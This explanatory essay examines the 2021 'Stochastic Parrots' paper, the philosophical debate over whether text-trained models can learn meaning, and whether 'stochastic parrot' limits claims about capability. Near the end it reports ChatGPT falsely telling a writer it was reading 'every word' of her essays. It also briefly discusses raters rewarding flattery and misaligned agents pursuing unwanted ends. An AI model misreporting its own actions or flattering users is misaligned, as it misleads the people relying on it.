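# "Stochastic Parrots": What the 2021 Critique Said Language Models Can Do, and Which Risks It Put First

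## What was the "Stochastic Parrots" paper?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) is a research paper on the risks of large language models, the AI systems that produce text by predicting it. Its four named authors are Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington; Angelina McMillan-Major, also at Washington; and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's AI ethics team at the time. The paper reports no experiments. It reviews published research on language models to ask whether building ever larger ones was worth the risks. The paper calls a language model a "stochastic parrot" because "stochastic" means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats speech without meaning anything by it.

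### How a language model is trained and used

Bender and colleagues define a language model as any system trained to predict a piece of text from the text around it. This broad definition covers both the word-counting programs that engineers built into speech recognisers in the early 1980s and GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020.

For a model like GPT-3, training goes roughly like this. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. It receives a stretch of text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software then looks up the token that did come next and shifts the parameters slightly, so that this token would have got a higher probability. Then the same again with the next stretch. GPT-3 went through 300 billion tokens in this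 way, more than four fifths of them from web pages. Nobody labels the text or supplies an explanation of what it is about. (Google's BERT, from 2018, is a variant: it fills in hidden words from the text on both sides.)

A language model produces text by repeating the same operation. A user types an opening, the model returns probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a token and adds it to the text. The longer text then goes back into the model.

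Until 2020, people who wanted a model to do a particular job, such as sorting reviews into good and bad, usually trained it further on thousands of labelled examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, showed that a model could often do the job with no change to its parameters if the opening text showed what the job was. For example, if the text gives a few English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence, the most likely continuation is that sentence's French translation.

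### Scaling, and what GPT-3 could do

"Scaling" in 2020 meant improving models by using more parameters, more text and more computation, while leaving the basic design much as it was. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had measured what this bought. Their yardstick was the loss: the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. For models with enough training text, the loss $L$ fell with the number of parameters $N$ as

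$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant that depends on how the text is cut into tokens. The exponent is tiny, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only about 5 percent. What caught people's attention was how regular the curve was. It held over six orders of magnitude in model size with no sign of levelling off, and Kaplan and colleagues expected larger models to do better still. GPT-3, at 175 billion parameters, was partly a test of that expectation, and its loss landed close to the curve. The formula is about prediction, though. It gives no direct answer to which tasks a lower loss will bring within reach.

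GPT-3's performance varied by task. When the prompt included worked examples, it got every two-digit addition right, 80 percent of three-digit additions and about 10 percent of five-digit ones. Brown and colleagues checked whether it was recalling answers, and found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data. GPT-3 could also use an invented word sensibly after a single definition, and write convincing news articles. About 80 Americans read a mix of human-written and GPT-3 articles, each around 200 words long, and told them apart 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. They were right 86 percent of the time when the machine-written articles came from a deliberately bad model.

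GPT-3's failures were also easy to find. In longer passages, it repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence. It had trouble with questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" It did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another, and it could not restore a word spelled backwards.

This was the state of things when Bender and her co-authors wrote their paper, in September and early October 2020. They set out the trend in a table of twelve recent models, of which these seven show the climb:

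| Year | Model | Developer | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT | Google | 340 million | 16 GB |
| 2019 | MegatronLM | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | T5-11B | Google | 11 billion | 745 GB |
| 2020 | T-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 billion | not given |
| 2021 | Switch-C | Google | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

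From BERT to Switch-C, the parameter count grew about 4,600-fold and the training text about 47-fold. The last two rows overstate the trend a little, because GShard and Switch-C use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, while GPT-3 uses all of its own. The full table also includes two models smaller than BERT, which came from a parallel effort to shrink these systems. Still, models were clearly getting bigger. Bender and colleagues did not dispute that bigger models scored higher, and they expected the growth to continue as long as that was true.

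### What the paper argues

"Stochastic Parrots" first discusses the energy use and financial cost of training language models. An earlier study by Emma Strubell and colleagues had estimated that training one translation model, including an automated search for its best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. That procedure used an unusual amount of energy; a single training run of BERT was estimated to use roughly as much as one flight across the United States. Bender and her co-authors care at least as much about who is harmed. They ask whether people in the Maldives or in flooded parts of Sudan should suffer the climate effects of English-language models when nobody is building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. High costs also keep poorer research groups out of the field.

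"Stochastic Parrots" also argues that a very large collection of web text is not necessarily varied, because some people write far more of the web than others, and because collecting and filtering the text skew it further. OpenAI gathered the text for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of Reddit's American users were men and 64 percent were under 30. Another widely used collection drops every page that contains any of about 400 listed words, most of them related to sex, and so loses pages that LGBTQ communities wrote for themselves. Models pick up the resulting biases. The paper also warns of "documentation debt", a term borrowed from earlier work on software code, which means that a dataset nobody documented when building it may be too large to document afterwards.

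A shorter section is about wasted research effort. Language models were doing well on one test of language understanding after another, and researchers were rushing to work on them: about a quarter of the papers sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Following an earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, Bender and colleagues hold that the models succeed at these tests by manipulating linguistic form, without understanding. If so, the high scores bring the field no closer to machines that understand language, and researchers would have done better to work on other methods and on smaller, carefully chosen datasets.

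The paper does not introduce the parrot metaphor until the sixth of its eight sections, on the harms of synthetic text. The authors describe a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language from its training data, according to how likely they are to combine, but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning themselves, because they are used to text that somebody wrote and can answer for. The authors argue that models may therefore spread stereotypes and abuse, and that extremists could fill a recruiting forum with imaginary sympathisers. Their most concrete case is a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". The arrest dates from 2017, before any model in the table existed, but the authors use it as an analogy to warn that the more fluent the output,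 the fewer clues a reader has that something went wrong. They also warn that a determined user can extract personal information from the training data, a risk unrelated to fluency.

"Stochastic Parrots" makes recommendations that are mostly about planning. Researchers should weigh environmental and financial costs before they start, and collect only as much data as they can document. They should also consult the people whom a system might hurt, and hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. The paper does not call for a ban. It grants that large models might help with automatic captions for deaf people, for example, and suggests watermarks to make synthetic text detectable. Its strongest warning is that systems that imitate people bring a "risk of extreme harms".

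### Publication and the dispute at Google

The paper began as an exchange of Twitter messages between Bender and Gebru. According to *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, the slides of a later talk by Bender (2022), seven authors finished it for a conference deadline of 7 October 2020, the conference accepted it on 22 December, and the final version was due on 22 January 2021. Switch-C, a 2021 model, must therefore have been added to the paper's table during revision. The published version lists only four names, including Mitchell's under the transparent pseudonym "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Google did not let its employees sign. The paper was presented on 10 March 2021 at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, according to UW News' *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks* (2021).

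By then the paper was famous because of what had happened at Google. In late November 2020 the company told Gebru to retract it or remove its employees' names. She objected and asked for reasons. On 2 December she announced that Google had forced her out; Google maintains that she resigned. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reports that Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper fell short of the company's standard and ignored recent work on efficiency and bias. On 19 February 2021 Google fired Mitchell. According to Kahn's *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021), the company said it fired her for removing confidential documents from its network, while she said she had been searching emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru.

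### The researchers who expected more from scaling

On 14 October 2020, a week after the paper's deadline, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021) summarised the meeting, without naming speakers, in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*. One participant said that the gains from scale felt "like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and several expected them to continue in much larger models. Another called GPT-3 the first system for which it was "not a dumb thing to ask whether it's AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can learn and understand anything a human can. Some participants thought instead that language models were bound to rely on shortcuts in the data and would never understand cause and effect.

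People who took the optimistic forecasts seriously also worried about what goals a much more capable system would pursue. A simple example from the workshop shows how those goals can go wrong. Training gives every token the same weight, so a model is penalized no more for getting someone's age wrong than for misplacing a preposition, although people mind the wrong age far more. A model could therefore do very well at its training objective and still fail its users where it matters to them. Getting better at the same objective would not necessarily fix this.

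In this debate, a misaligned system is one that effectively pursues ends its developers or users did not want. If the system only completes text, the result may be just a bad sentence. Researchers who worried about misalignment were thinking of agents, which are models set up to take many steps towards a goal. A more capable misaligned agent would go further in the wrong direction. Brown and colleagues had touched on this problem. They listed the equal weighting of tokens among GPT-3's limitations, suggested that useful systems might be better thought of as taking goal-directed actions, and proposed learning the objective from people.

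The line between the camps was less sharp in 2020 than it later became. The summary by Tamkin and colleagues gives alignment one paragraph and bias most of a page. Two of the summary's four authors, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and Jack Clark, who had worked there, are among the commenters listed in the parrots paper's acknowledgments. The summary also refers readers to Bender and Gebru for further references.

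## Why did Bender and Koller think text alone cannot teach meaning?

A year before the parrots paper, Bender had argued that language models work without reference to meaning. She made the argument with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; "NLU" stands for natural language understanding). Researchers were writing at the time that models such as BERT "understood" or "comprehended" text. Bender and Koller thought this was a mistake that more data would not fix. They argued that a system trained only on linguistic form has no way, even in principle, to learn meaning.

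### Form, meaning and understanding

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, or the movements of a speaker's mouth. A communicative intent is what someone wants to get across by using an expression. It is always about something outside language, such as the room the speaker is in, a bank account, or an imaginary world.

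Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation, the set of all pairs $(e, i)$ such that people can use the expression $e$ to convey the intent $i$. Understanding an expression then means recovering $i$ from $e$.

The conventional meaning of an expression is what it contributes every time anybody uses it. When a guest says "It's cold in here", the conventional meaning is always a remark about temperature, but the guest may want the window shut or may want an excuse to leave. A listener works out which by combining the conventional meaning with what they know about the room and the guest. So someone who knew the conventional meaning of every English sentence would still have to work out what speakers intended. Bender and Koller think that a system given only form cannot learn even the conventional meanings, because those also have to connect to something outside the text.

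### The octopus, and the programs nobody runs

In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other text messages through an undersea cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. He is extremely intelligent and very good at spotting statistical patterns, but he knows no English at first and has never seen anything on land. He listens until he can predict with great accuracy how B will reply to A. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

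For a while this works. Most of the messages are small talk, and a reply only has to sound like B. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks B for thoughts on it. O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so he cannot build the thing and try it. What he can do is notice that the message resembles earlier ones and send what B usually sent back, something like "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. But in that case, Bender and Koller argue, A has done all the work of giving the reply a meaning. (The 2021 paper's point about readers who supply the meaning themselves is already here.)

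Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. Stock praise would not help her. Bender and Koller argue that a helpful answer requires knowing which things in the world the words refer to, and that A would discover O's deception at this point if she survived.

A second example replaces English with Java, a programming language. A model is trained on all the correct Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but the code is never run, and the training data doesn't show what a program produces for a given input. The model is then asked to execute a program. Bender and Koller consider this plainly impossible, since the code alone does not include instructions for carrying it out.

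In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an essay on the debate that followed, Julian Michael argues that the bear example is meant to help readers see what a system trained on form lacks, not to serve as a decisive test. Bender and Koller's thesis is only that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose such a system, so the passable bear advice that the blogger Gwern Branwen got from GPT-3 does not refute it. But as Michael notes, a claim this weak is also very hard to support with examples, including the failed GPT-2 outputs that Bender and Koller printed in their appendix. Their argument also differs from John Searle's older "Chinese room", because Searle held that a machine following rules would not understand language even if its behaviour were perfect, whereas Bender and Koller expect the octopus to make mistakes.

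### The argument in steps

With the illustrations removed, the 2020 argument has four premises:

1. To understand an expression is to recover the communicative intent behind it.
2. Communicative intents are about things outside language.
3. A language model learns from linguistic form and nothing else.
4. Form by itself, in any quantity, does not give a learner enough to work out how expressions relate to things outside language.

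*Conclusion:* a language model cannot learn to understand language.

The parrots paper draws a further conclusion, that the model's output has no meaning except what readers put into it. This needs one more premise:

5. A text has a meaning of its own only if whatever produced it had a communicative intent.

In 2021, Bender and her co-authors argued that a language model has no communicative intent, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.

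*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Against premise 4: text carries traces of the world

People wrote the training text while looking at the world and wanting things from each other, and the text probably shows some of that. Michael points out that the argument "it is not in the data, so nobody can learn it" would rule out far too much, since statisticians regularly recover variables they never observed from the patterns those variables leave in the observed data.

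Michael extends the octopus story. Suppose O has worked out from the messages how every colour word ranks from light to dark, from warm to cool and from saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those terms refers to. O then swims ashore and asks A to show him an example of each. He can now pick out lavender, although nobody has ever pointed at anything lavender in front of him. The only answer Michael can accept is that O learned what "lavender" means "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender granted something close to this in an online discussion of the 2020 paper. She wrote that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle combine it with the structure of language and learn a great deal, though she did not claim that doing so was easy or that any such system existed.

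The Java example has a similar weakness. Public code is full of unit tests, which are short statements that a piece of code should give a certain result, for example that `square(4)` equals 16. Bender and Koller answered that the developer would have to equip the learner to recognise and interpret tests, which would already amount to partial grounding, meaning some connection between the symbols and what they are about. Michael is not persuaded. He argues that a model in effect has to work out `square(4)` to predict what follows "`square(4)` equals", and that it meets this task in the ordinary course of predicting text, without anyone telling it that tests are special.

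This seems right, and it weakens premise 4 considerably. It leaves only the claim that some piece of meaning cannot come from form, and that piece may be small. Michael does agree with Bender and Koller that a model trained on web text has no particular reason to separate what is true from what encyclopedias commonly report or what American schools teach. These overlap heavily, but the differences matter to a user who wants facts.

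Premise 1 is about intents, whereas colours and code concern the world. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that text also reveals its authors' intents. An author with a strange belief will tend to keep writing in line with it, so a model that can infer what sort of author wrote a document will predict the rest of it better.

Andreas tried this out on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe everything in both, even where they conflict. Each article consists of ten statements by a single author and does not state the author's type. He trained a small network on 10,000 such articles and had it generate its own. About a third of these fitted the first type of author and a third the second. When the network was halfway through an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's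 type from its internal state with 98 percent accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state to its average value for authors of the first type, 89 percent of the time the network produced statements that such authors believe. The network had learned to represent the author's type without being given it in training, and its output depended on that representation.

In a real-world example from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a model on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. They found a single unit whose activity predicted with 92 percent accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. When they fixed this unit at its highest or lowest value, the model generated favourable or hostile reviews, respectively.

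Andreas acknowledges that the network trained on the encyclopedia has no communicative intent of its own, since it contradicts itself from one article to the next, and that the experiments cover only a small part of what an author might believe or want. But premise 1 defines understanding as recovering someone else's intent, and whether a reviewer meant to praise a product is surely part of that intent. A defender of premise 4 could answer that "praise" is the experimenters' label, and that for the network the unit is just another pattern in the text. The dispute is then once more about how much the octopus on the beach still has to learn after somebody has shown him a few examples.

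### For premise 4: what has been proved

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes the dispute about unit tests. It assumes a perfect learner with unlimited data. The learner can query an oracle about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is the information a unit test provides. After finitely many queries, it must assign each expression a representation. A second program, without access to the oracle, must then use two representations and a context to decide whether the expressions are equal in that context. Merrill and colleagues use this ability as a stand-in for understanding.

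This is possible in languages they call "strongly transparent", in which each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. In simple arithmetic, for example, 2+6 is always 8. For such a language, the learner lists all possible strings in a fixed order. It then goes down the list for each expression until the oracle confirms a match, and represents the expression by the position of that match. Since 2+6 and 8 match the same first string, they get the same number, and the second program only has to compare numbers.

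The learner can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of tiny programs that each check whether some number $n$, written in the program, is smaller than a constant $k$. The value of $k$, which may be any whole number or infinity, never appears in the code. The learner has to determine whether "$n < k$" is always equivalent to "True". Suppose it tries many values of $n$, up to 1,000, and the oracle confirms the equivalence each time. Then $k$ could be infinite, but it could also be 1,001. Both fit everything the learner has seen, so it will produce the same representations in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Trying larger numbers doesn't help, because some larger finite $k$ would still fit the results.

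The proof is sound, but it supports premise 4 less than the paper's title suggests. Running these programs would produce the same answers that the oracle gives, so a learner with a computer would still be unable to find the value of $k$. The standard is also severe, because one mistake anywhere in an infinite range counts as failure. Merrill and colleagues note that if $n$ has an upper limit, the learner can find $k$ quickly by repeatedly halving the range. They model meaning as depending only on the surrounding text, with no changing world outside it. They make no strong claim about English, though they expect natural language to be harder than code.

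A newer result works with probabilities. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, write $M$ for the meaning a speaker intends, $U$ for the utterance and $C$ for the context that speaker and listener share. The uncertainty about $M$ that remains once someone has seen only $U$ splits into two parts:

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U).$$

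The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even in context, which Cheng and Cotterell take to be small because people usually understand each other. The other is what only the context can clear up. If there are $N$ possible meanings, the probability $p$ that any decoder finds the right one from the utterance alone satisfies

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log(N-1)},$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. The more an utterance leaves to context, the lower the ceiling, however much text the decoder has learned from.

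They tested this on about 900,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" A fifth of the lines had a missing pronoun, and the task was to pick the right pronoun out of twelve for every line. The formula gave a maximum score of about 93 percent. Copying the pronoun where there was one and otherwise guessing "I" scored 85 percent, and predictions from the internal states of models with 2 to 14 billion parameters scored hardly better.

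However, the same bound would apply to a native speaker who saw only one subtitle. It measures what a single utterance leaves open, not what a lifetime of reading fails to teach. The context $C$ also includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot usually receives. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding such context to future work.

### Against premises 1 and 2: meaning as conceptual role

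Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, think that Bender and Koller are wrong about where meaning comes from. Their example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of glass, or make them microscopic, or make them bigger than a house for very large parcels. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps, yet everybody knows that a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The concept is defined by its role among other concepts such as payment, letter and delivery, a view philosophers call conceptual role theory. The theory also accounts for words like "justice", and for "perpetual motion machine", a term that cannot refer to anything.

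A model could learn relations between concepts from text. Once it assigns a high probability to people attaching stamps to letters so that the letters can be delivered, it has part of the concept of a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill claim no more than that, and they agree that the octopus lacks some of what people know about coconuts, such as how they look. So nobody in this exchange thinks the octopus could find a coconut on a beach without help. They disagree about whether the knowledge he does have counts as meaning.

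The reply has two gaps. Piantadosi and Hill say that Bender and Koller assume that reference, the link from a word to a thing, is the key to meaning. But premise 1 is about intents, and an intent can concern justice or an impossible machine. Piantadosi and Hill's reply is weaker on intents. They consider it "probable" that large models do some implicit planning when they produce a sentence, which in 2022 was largely a guess. The second gap is in what they count as having a conceptual role. Part of their evidence is that models place words near each other roughly where people judge them similar. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes, conceptual role theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to which thoughts follow from which. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the approach even for the word "and",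 whose meaning many conceptual role theorists reduce to a pair of logical rules, and maintain that a model's "and" means nothing.

### Against premise 5: meaning without a speaker's intent

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use two examples to show how little it takes for a word to refer. In one, ants crawling through sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, a student called Luke texts a friend the same sentence, which is all he has ever read about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke has said something false about Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved the result, but the ants have said nothing about anyone. Although Luke has never met Peano and could not tell him from Gödel, he can refer to him because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, person by person, to Peano himself. In the same way,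 people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm".

A language model learns from strings with this kind of history. If the model counts as a member of the community, its "Peano" refers to Peano, regardless of what the model has experienced. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether it counts, because membership might require at least an implicit intention to use words as others use them, and they do not claim to know whether models have one.

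They also point out that Bender and Koller asked a different question, which was whether a model can learn how words relate to what they mean. A word can refer even when its user has learned very little, as Luke shows. The octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts, but he still couldn't help someone during a bear attack. So the reply counts against premise 5 but not against the 2020 argument.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, attack premise 5. They describe a doctor who means to text a child at school "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends the message to a nurse, who gives a patient a test at four. The doctor didn't intend to tell the nurse anything, but it would be bizarre to say that the message was meaningless and the nurse under an illusion. Similarly, someone who says "tennis bat" by mistake for "tennis racket" has used the word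 "bat" with its usual meaning, without intending to. On this view, words carry meaning through convention and the history of their use, and whoever or whatever produces them need not have a mind. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly argues that a model's output can be meaningful because it depends on a language that already exists.

One could object that the doctor normally does mean things, and that slips count as language only because of that. Still, Stone and Stojnić have a practical point that should appeal to critics of chatbots. In 2025 ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays, when it had not retrieved them. Calling that statement false implies that it means something. The parrots paper's warning would lose little without premise 5, because a meaningful falsehood that nobody vouches for is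 at least as troubling as a meaningless string of words.

### Does premise 3 still describe the models people use?

GPT-3 fitted premise 3, but as Cheng and Cotterell observe, the most capable models are no longer trained on text alone. Bender and Koller had allowed for this in 2020. They wrote that if the training data add something to form, a system can conceivably learn meaning, to the extent that the added data represent communicative intent. For example, a model trained on captioned pictures could learn to connect "coconut" with the look of a coconut, which the octopus could not do. Captions give less information about why anyone mentioned coconuts. The concession therefore covers part of meaning, and it does not commit Bender to saying that any particular model understands.

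Developers also train language models on feedback from people. They ask raters which of several answers they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model to score well with it. Cheng and Cotterell describe this feedback as a signal about communicative success that raw text lacks. Stone and Stojnić doubt that it gives a chatbot intents of its own. The scores attach to wordings, not to a message the system is trying to convey, and they reflect the average taste of paid raters, who often like flattery, more than the beliefs of the person typing. That is a good reason to doubt that chatbots mean what they say, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can work out what a user means, which is all that premise 1 requires. A rater who marks an answer down for missing the point of a question supplies a little information about what the questioner wanted.

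Training on the results of actions departs furthest from premise 3. A model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the training rewards programs that pass their tests. Bender and Koller's Java example depended on the learner never seeing what a program does, but this training is based mainly on what programs do. The results reach the model as more text, but they are also the effects of something the model did. Acting helps to separate causes from correlations, which Michael suspected an octopus who only listened might never manage. So by Bender and Koller's own standard, their argument gives no reason to think that such a model cannot learn what programs mean. This conclusion extends less easily to everyday language, since running code teaches a model little about bears or frightened people. Experiments are needed to find out how much of people's intent a model recovers after all this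 training, because it cannot be worked out in advance from premises about form.

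## Is "stochastic parrot" a claim about what models can do?

Many people hear "stochastic parrot" as a claim that language models can't do much. Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* notes that the phrase spread particularly among people who wanted to play down what ChatGPT and similar systems could do. In November 2026, when Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). He meant the title as a joke, but many people on social media missed it and scolded him for using a demeaning term. Both the joke and the scolding make sense only if the phrase implies that the models can't do much.

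Bender denies that "stochastic parrot" is a claim about what models can do. In May 2026 she wrote that the phrase is a description, or a metaphor, rather than an argument or an empirical hypothesis, and that it doesn't place models on any scale of capability. Whether she is right depends a good deal on which sentences of the 2021 paper are considered.

### The defining passage

The phrase comes at the end of a passage about how people understand each other. Bender and colleagues observe that speakers keep track of what their listeners believe and want, and that readers do the same with an author they have never met. They say a language model produces text without communicative intent, a "model of the world", or a model of "the reader's state of mind". They argue that it can't have these because the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and the machine lacks "the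 ability to do that".

This reason supports some of these denials better than others. The lack of listeners is relevant to whether a language model has intent, and perhaps to whether it has a model of its readers. The lack of listeners has little to do with whether it has a model of the world, since people can learn geography alone with an atlas. Denying that a language model has a model of the world requires the 2020 argument that form does not give a learner enough to work with.

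Then comes the definition, on which a language model is "haphazardly stitching together" pieces of its training data. How much this rules out depends on the size of the pieces. The oldest language models fit it almost literally. Such a program estimates the probability of a word $w$ after the few words $h$ before it by counting:

$$P(w \mid h) = \frac{\text{count}(h\,w)}{\text{count}(h)}.$$

If $h$ never occurred in the training text, the fraction is zero over zero, and the program has to fall back on a shorter $h$. It can only join short runs of words it has seen. GPT-3 has no such table, and it can continue openings that nobody has written before. Its output still consists of tokens it has seen, but so does every possible English text, so the description excludes nothing if the pieces are tokens. If the pieces are whole sentences, the description is wrong about most of what GPT-3 writes.

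Bender has since rejected the idea that the phrase means models copy long passages. In an October 2024 interview, published in *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), she said that "stochastic" was meant to convey that the parroting is not verbatim. She also said that the verb "to parrot" is a better source for the metaphor than the bird, since actual parrots undoubtedly have inner lives.

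The paper makes four claims that people tend to conflate when they use the phrase: that the text means nothing to the system, that the system has no model of the world or of the reader, that models succeed only where form is enough, and that nobody is accountable for what the text says. Addition helps to distinguish them. Suppose a model with no calculator attached correctly answers 5,912 when asked for 4,817 + 1,095, and does equally well with random ten-digit numbers. There are about $8 \times 10^{19}$ pairs of ten-digit numbers, and GPT-3 was trained on $3 \times 10^{11}$ tokens. Even if every token had been a complete worked sum, the text would have covered fewer than one pair in 200 million, so such a model is not looking the answers up.

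### Meaning and understanding

The correct answer isn't evidence of communicative intent, since a pocket calculator also gives 5,912 and nobody thinks it intends to communicate. Bender has been consistent about this. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she answers the retort that people are stochastic parrots too. She says people do reuse phrases, but "because they're meaningful to us", and a comparison of observable form alone leaves that out. Better output would therefore give her no reason to change her mind. In the 2024 interview she went further and said that the phrase means a model has "no inner life". The 2021 definition doesn't mention inner lives, and test scores can't show whether a model has one.

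Bender and colleagues also hold that models do not understand language, and here they do appeal to performance. Their section on wasted research effort says this lack of understanding "can be shown by careful manipulation of the test data". For example, suppose the right answers in a reasoning test contain the word "not" more often than the wrong ones. A model can then score well by choosing whichever answer contains "not". When researchers rewrite the test so that the word is equally common in right and wrong answers, the score drops.

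A drop like that is good evidence against understanding, but a score that held up would have been at least some evidence for it. One possible reply is that the theoretical argument from form, which "Stochastic Parrots" cites in the very next sentence, is enough by itself. If it were, though, the test results would be irrelevant. In the example of the sums, random ten-digit numbers already serve as the rewritten test, because they leave the model no superficial cue to exploit.

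### A model of the world or of the reader

Evidence could refute this claim more directly than any of the others, because the authors say such a model cannot be there, so finding one would show they were wrong.

The sums suggest that the system contains some procedure for addition, although numbers may not count as part of "the world". To test whether it models the reader's state of mind, suppose the user adds, "I keep getting 5,812," and the model's reply is that the user forgot to carry from the tens to the hundreds. That slip produces exactly 5,812, so a natural explanation is that the system represents what the user did, but the reply could also come from the many web pages about this mistake. Behaviour alone may not settle the question. Researchers can learn more by altering the representation inside the model, as Andreas did with the representation of the writers in his invented encyclopedia.

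The one remaining defense is that the paper's sentence denies only that the *text* is grounded in a model of the world, not that the system contains one. But if changing the system's representation of the world changes the text to match, then the text depends on that representation. It is hard to see what more "grounded" could require, unless the text must also mean something to the system, which is a separate claim.

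### Tasks that form can solve

Bender and colleagues write in their introduction that language models succeed only in tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". This sounds more like a limit on what models can do than anything else in the paper does, but they never say which tasks those are.

The school method of addition works on digits alone, and a child can follow it without any idea what the numbers are for. So when a model adds correctly, a defender can conclude that addition was one of the tasks that can be solved by manipulating form. The same reply is available for almost any task. According to Aaronson, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step by fixed rules, with no grasp of what the steps are about. That, too, can count as manipulating form. Finding such a proof is different from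 checking it, but the paper offers no way to tell whether finding it requires meaning. The claim is therefore compatible even with proving the Riemann hypothesis, so it sets no limit on what models can do.

Bender and Koller made a bolder claim in 2020. A commenter on *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, recalls that they claimed completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond "any pure LM", meaning a model trained only to predict text. This was a claim about capability, and it was wrong, since GPT-3 was such a model and got every two-digit addition right. The 2021 paper contains no comparable example, which makes its claim vaguer and harder to refute.

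The wording still lowers expectations of what models can do. "Stochastic Parrots" says that models "cheat" their way through tests and that researchers may have been "led down the garden path". "Cheat" suggests that there is a proper way to pass and that the models did not use it. The paper also calls model output "synthetic and therefore not credible" in a passage on people who might ask a model for dangerous knowledge. The "therefore" means that how far anyone should believe a text depends on how it was produced. This is a claim about reliability, and a model that gets 999 out of 1,000 sums right is evidence against it.

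Elsewhere, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" gives models more credit, noting that newer ones can take on summarising and question answering with very little retraining. It partly qualifies this by calling these only "apparently meaning-manipulating tasks".

### Accountability

If someone puts a model's sum into an invoice and the sum is wrong, the model cannot apologise, pay the money back or lose its job. This is true however rarely the model makes mistakes, so good performance cannot refute the point.

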